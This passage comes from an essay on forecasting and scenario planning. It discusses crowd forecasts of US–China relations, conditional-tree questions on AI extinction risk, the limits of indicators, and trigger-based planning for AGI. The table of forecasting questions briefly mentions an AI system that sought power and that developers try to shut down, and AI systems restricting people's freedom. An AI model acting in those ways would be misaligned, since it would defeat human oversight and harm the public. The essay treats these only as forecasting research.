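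The first results were encouraging. CSET's *Crowd Performance Analysis* examined the first 16 of these questions to resolve and suggested that the crowd might be good at spotting when data would depart from historical trends. A March 2021 CSET post reported in its title that the crowd had outperformed projections from historical data. But 16 questions is a small sample, and in the first year of a pandemic, anyone who read the news had an advantage over projections from older data.

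The crowd's forecast of American goods trade with China in 2021 was about $150 billion too low. Census Bureau figures put the total at about $655 billion, within $10 billion of the simple projection. Trade was supposed to be a measure of tensions between the two countries, but it recovered even though relations had hardly improved. The Biden administration had kept most of President Trump's tariffs.

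By 2025, tensions had risen and the AI industry was booming, as in Tense Economic-Security Balance. The crowd's forecasts had favoured two of the three scenarios, but a random choice of two would have included the right one two-thirds of the time. The deep division between the Defense Department and AI companies was less evident that year, when four leading AI companies accepted defence contracts worth up to $200 million each.

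In a second trial, CSET interviewed people with a stake in the relationship between the Defense Department and Silicon Valley, used the interviews to break the subject into questions, and collected forecasts from the interviewees and the crowd. Foretell became part of INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the American government, in January 2022. More recently, Anca Agachi and Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen of RAND and Molly Hickman of Metaculus proposed *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. The method breaks scenarios into drivers and observable signals, and feeds the resulting forecasts back into the scenarios in time for an organisation's planning cycle. It also selects questions by how informative they are, which Foretell had not measured.

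### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a way of finding informative questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events, usually at three successive dates, that would change this estimate substantially and had at least a 10 percent chance of happening. For each event, they gave the estimate they would hold if it happened, producing a tree in which each branch leads to a different probability of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas produced the most valuable questions. Its staff turned the ideas into 75 questions with precise conditions.

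Eight superforecasters then rated the questions. All had taken part in the Institute's eight-week search for cruxes between sceptical and concerned forecasters. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 questions, and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. For every event C, they estimated its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened. The researchers used these answers to calculate the value of information:

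VOI = P(C) × KL(estimate if C happens, current estimate) + P(not C) × KL(estimate if C doesn't happen, current estimate)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Adrian and colleagues used to keep central bank scenarios close to a baseline. Here it measures how much an answer would change the forecaster's estimate. The researchers divided the VOI by its highest possible value, which a question reaches if its answer would remove all of the forecaster's uncertainty. The score is therefore the share of that uncertainty the answer would remove on average. The indicator in the worked example, with its 80 and 20 percent, would score about 24 percent.

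Most of the real questions scored far lower. The table gives average scores for five of them and, in brackets, the average factor by which each event would multiply the estimated chance of extinction.

| Event | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.6% (×13) | 1.3% (×1.9) |
| By 2030, AI revenue has doubled every two years | 1.7% (×2.5) | 0.6% (×1.2) |
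| By 2030, experts think pathogens that could cause extinction will soon be cheap and feasible to make | 1.4% (×1.9) | 0.2% (×0.8) |
| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system that sought power | 1.6% (×2.4) | 3.0% (×1.4) |
| By 2070, no AI system is both highly capable and aligned with human aims | 0.4% (×0.8) | 14.7% (×1.5) |

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. If the two kinds were equally good, such a difference would have a 2.5 percent probability of arising by chance. But the average interview question would remove only 1.2 percent of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The comparison favoured the interview questions because most of them had reached the shortlist by scoring well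 in a first round, judged partly by the same eight superforecasters, while the platform questions had been chosen only for their popularity.

The superforecasters' highest-rated question for 2030, on AI systems restricting people's freedom, ranked first because one respondent scored it at 25 percent, while the other seven averaged about half a percent. This respondent gave the event a probability of only 0.5 percent, but would have raised their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. Since 0.5 percent of 10 percent is 0.05 percent, the event accounted for half of the extinction risk this respondent saw. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two individual questions, so the study is better evidence for the interview method than for any particular warning sign.

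The superforecasters later considered every combination of their four most informative events. On average, their estimate of extinction risk would rise almost elevenfold if all four happened and fall to about a third of its original level if none did. Two of the seven who answered had meanwhile raised their unconditional estimates about fourfold. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that thinking through the scenarios may itself have caused this increase, as the experiments on imagination would predict.

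### How the link can fail

An indicator that is equally likely in every scenario leaves the weights unchanged. If the indicator in the worked example had an 80 percent chance in every scenario, the example's scenario would stay at 14 percent whether or not the indicator occurred. Someone writing a vivid story can easily miss this, because they ask what people would see if the story were coming true and may forget to ask how often people would see it anyway. The release of GPT-5, which one of the 2023 workshop's scenarios had dated correctly, was an indicator of this kind. So were two of the popular platform questions, about AI-made films and chess-playing language models, which scored 0.00 percent.

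Organisers can also choose questions because they are easy to resolve. Suppose the indicator is a rise in international tension, which has an 80 percent chance of happening in the scenario and a 20 percent chance otherwise. The question, however, is about trade figures, which are right about tension only 70 percent of the time. The probability that the figures point to a rise in tension is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62 percent, in the scenario, and 38 percent otherwise. If they do, the scenario's weight rises from 14 percent to only 21 percent, instead of the 39 percent that a confirmed rise in tension would justify. An analyst who treated the trade figures as a direct measure of tension would be almost twice as confident in the scenario as the evidence allowed. But questions closer to the real concern often need a panel of experts to resolve them, and people may dispute the panel's judgment.

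The likelihoods are harder to check, because they come from the same people as the weights. Someone who doubts the scenario might give the indicator a 30 percent chance if the scenario is true and 20 percent if it isn't, and its occurrence would then raise the weight only to 20 percent. In McCaslin and colleagues' study, if no AI is both highly capable and aligned by 2070, the concerned experts would become more worried about extinction and the superforecasters less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AI to mean that nobody had built very capable AI. The event wouldn't bring the two groups' forecasts closer, because each group interprets it based on its prior beliefs about how fast AI will advance.

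Later events may never test these likelihoods. In August 2024, Metaculus published the Institute's question on extinction and four of its indicators, along with "conditional pairs", in which forecasters estimate the chance of extinction if an indicator happens and if it doesn't. Only one forecast in each pair can be scored, because the other's condition will turn out false. The superforecasters gave a 6 percent chance to AI unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. By their own estimate, there is therefore about a 94 percent chance that their forecast of extinction after such a disaster will go untested. The series ends in 2100, and if extinction happens, nobody will be alive to score the forecasts.

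Question clusters are still useful despite these problems. Once an analyst has written down 80 and 20 percent, colleagues can object to either number before anyone knows the answer. The indicators also resolve, so forecasters learn whether they understand the next few years, even if they can't learn the same about 2050. The main drawback is the amount of work. McCaslin and colleagues needed more than 20 interviews and 75 carefully written questions, and they recommend the full process only for important, well-funded subjects.

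### Writing scenarios without ranking them

All of these methods start from a list of scenarios, so forecasting cannot give weight to a scenario that nobody wrote. Abdelwahed and colleagues argue in *Polyscene* (October 2026) that workshops produce only three to five scenarios and tend towards familiar ones. In their example of six countries, 15 possible wars can combine in 32,768 ways.

The Polyscene program starts from an analyst's description of the actors, their aims, the events that can happen and the rules that limit them. For example, in a simplified version of Shell's exercise, an oil embargo can last only while the cartel stays united. The analyst also sets the maximum number of events in a story. The program then returns one story for each distinct outcome it can reach. An earlier system from IBM scored stories by estimated likelihood before grouping them into scenarios. Polyscene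 doesn't score them, so a surprising future has the same chance of appearing as a familiar one.

The five wars the program generated included all three real ones, which five randomly chosen pairs of countries would do only about 2 percent of the time. Either the model reflects something real about the countries' relations or hindsight shaped its rules. A second test, on shipping, was easier to pass because two kinds of disruption can combine in only three ways. For the Suez Canal, the program produced a closed route, diverted ships, and both together. These outcomes covered the blockage of March 2021 and the diversions from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but the program did not produce the factory stoppages of January 2024.

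Leaving out likelihoods keeps unfamiliar futures in consideration only if the analyst's rules and budget allow them. A limit of five events excludes any outcome that needs six, even if each step is almost certain. The stories could still be used to write question clusters, because each is a sequence of definite events. In the Shell example, the disruption story begins with a war and the other with a split in the cartel, so a question about either event would help distinguish them. Forecasters would still have to estimate how likely each event is in each story.

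### Acting on triggers

In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures instead of when AGI will arrive. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, especially those for which nobody has prepared. They recommend this approach partly because almost no forecasting questions about AGI have resolved, so decision-makers can't tell whose probabilities to trust.

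Different preparations depend on different evidence. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do and whether those abilities help attackers more than defenders. Help for workers can follow observed job losses, and investment in innovation should continue whatever anyone believes about timing. The report also proposes triggers, which are observable events that require planners to reconsider their assumptions. Examples include AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. These proposals are based on an analogy with defence planning, and nobody has tested them against alternatives. Language models wrote most of the report's first draft under the direction of human researchers.

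The strongest argument for triggers is that people can agree on one without agreeing on a probability. In the earlier sea wall example, the taller wall is worth building if the chance of a rapid rise exceeds 15 percent. Suppose an indicator is again 80 percent likely to appear if the rise is coming and 20 percent likely otherwise, and the town loses nothing by waiting for it. A councillor who starts at 5 percent would move to 17 percent if the indicator appeared, and vote for the wall. One who starts at 40 percent would move to 14 percent if it didn't appear, and vote against. Everyone who starts between about 4 and 41 percent can support building the wall only if the indicator appears.

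They still need to agree roughly on the 80 and 20 percent, so choosing a good trigger takes the same kind of judgment as writing a good forecasting question. The trigger also needs a clear definition. A company where AI writes 90 percent of the code but people choose every experiment might say that it has automated most of its research or hardly any of it. Planners can't prepare for every possibility, so anyone who calls a scenario plausible enough to plan for has already judged that its probability isn't negligible.

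Scenario weights matter most when preparation takes longer than the warning allows. If the sea wall takes ten years to build and the indicator appears five years before the water rises, the council has to decide before the indicator appears, while its members still disagree about whether the chance is 5 or 40 percent. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for AI. Some credible forecasters expect AGI within one to four years, and if they are right, much of the preparation their report recommends may come too late.
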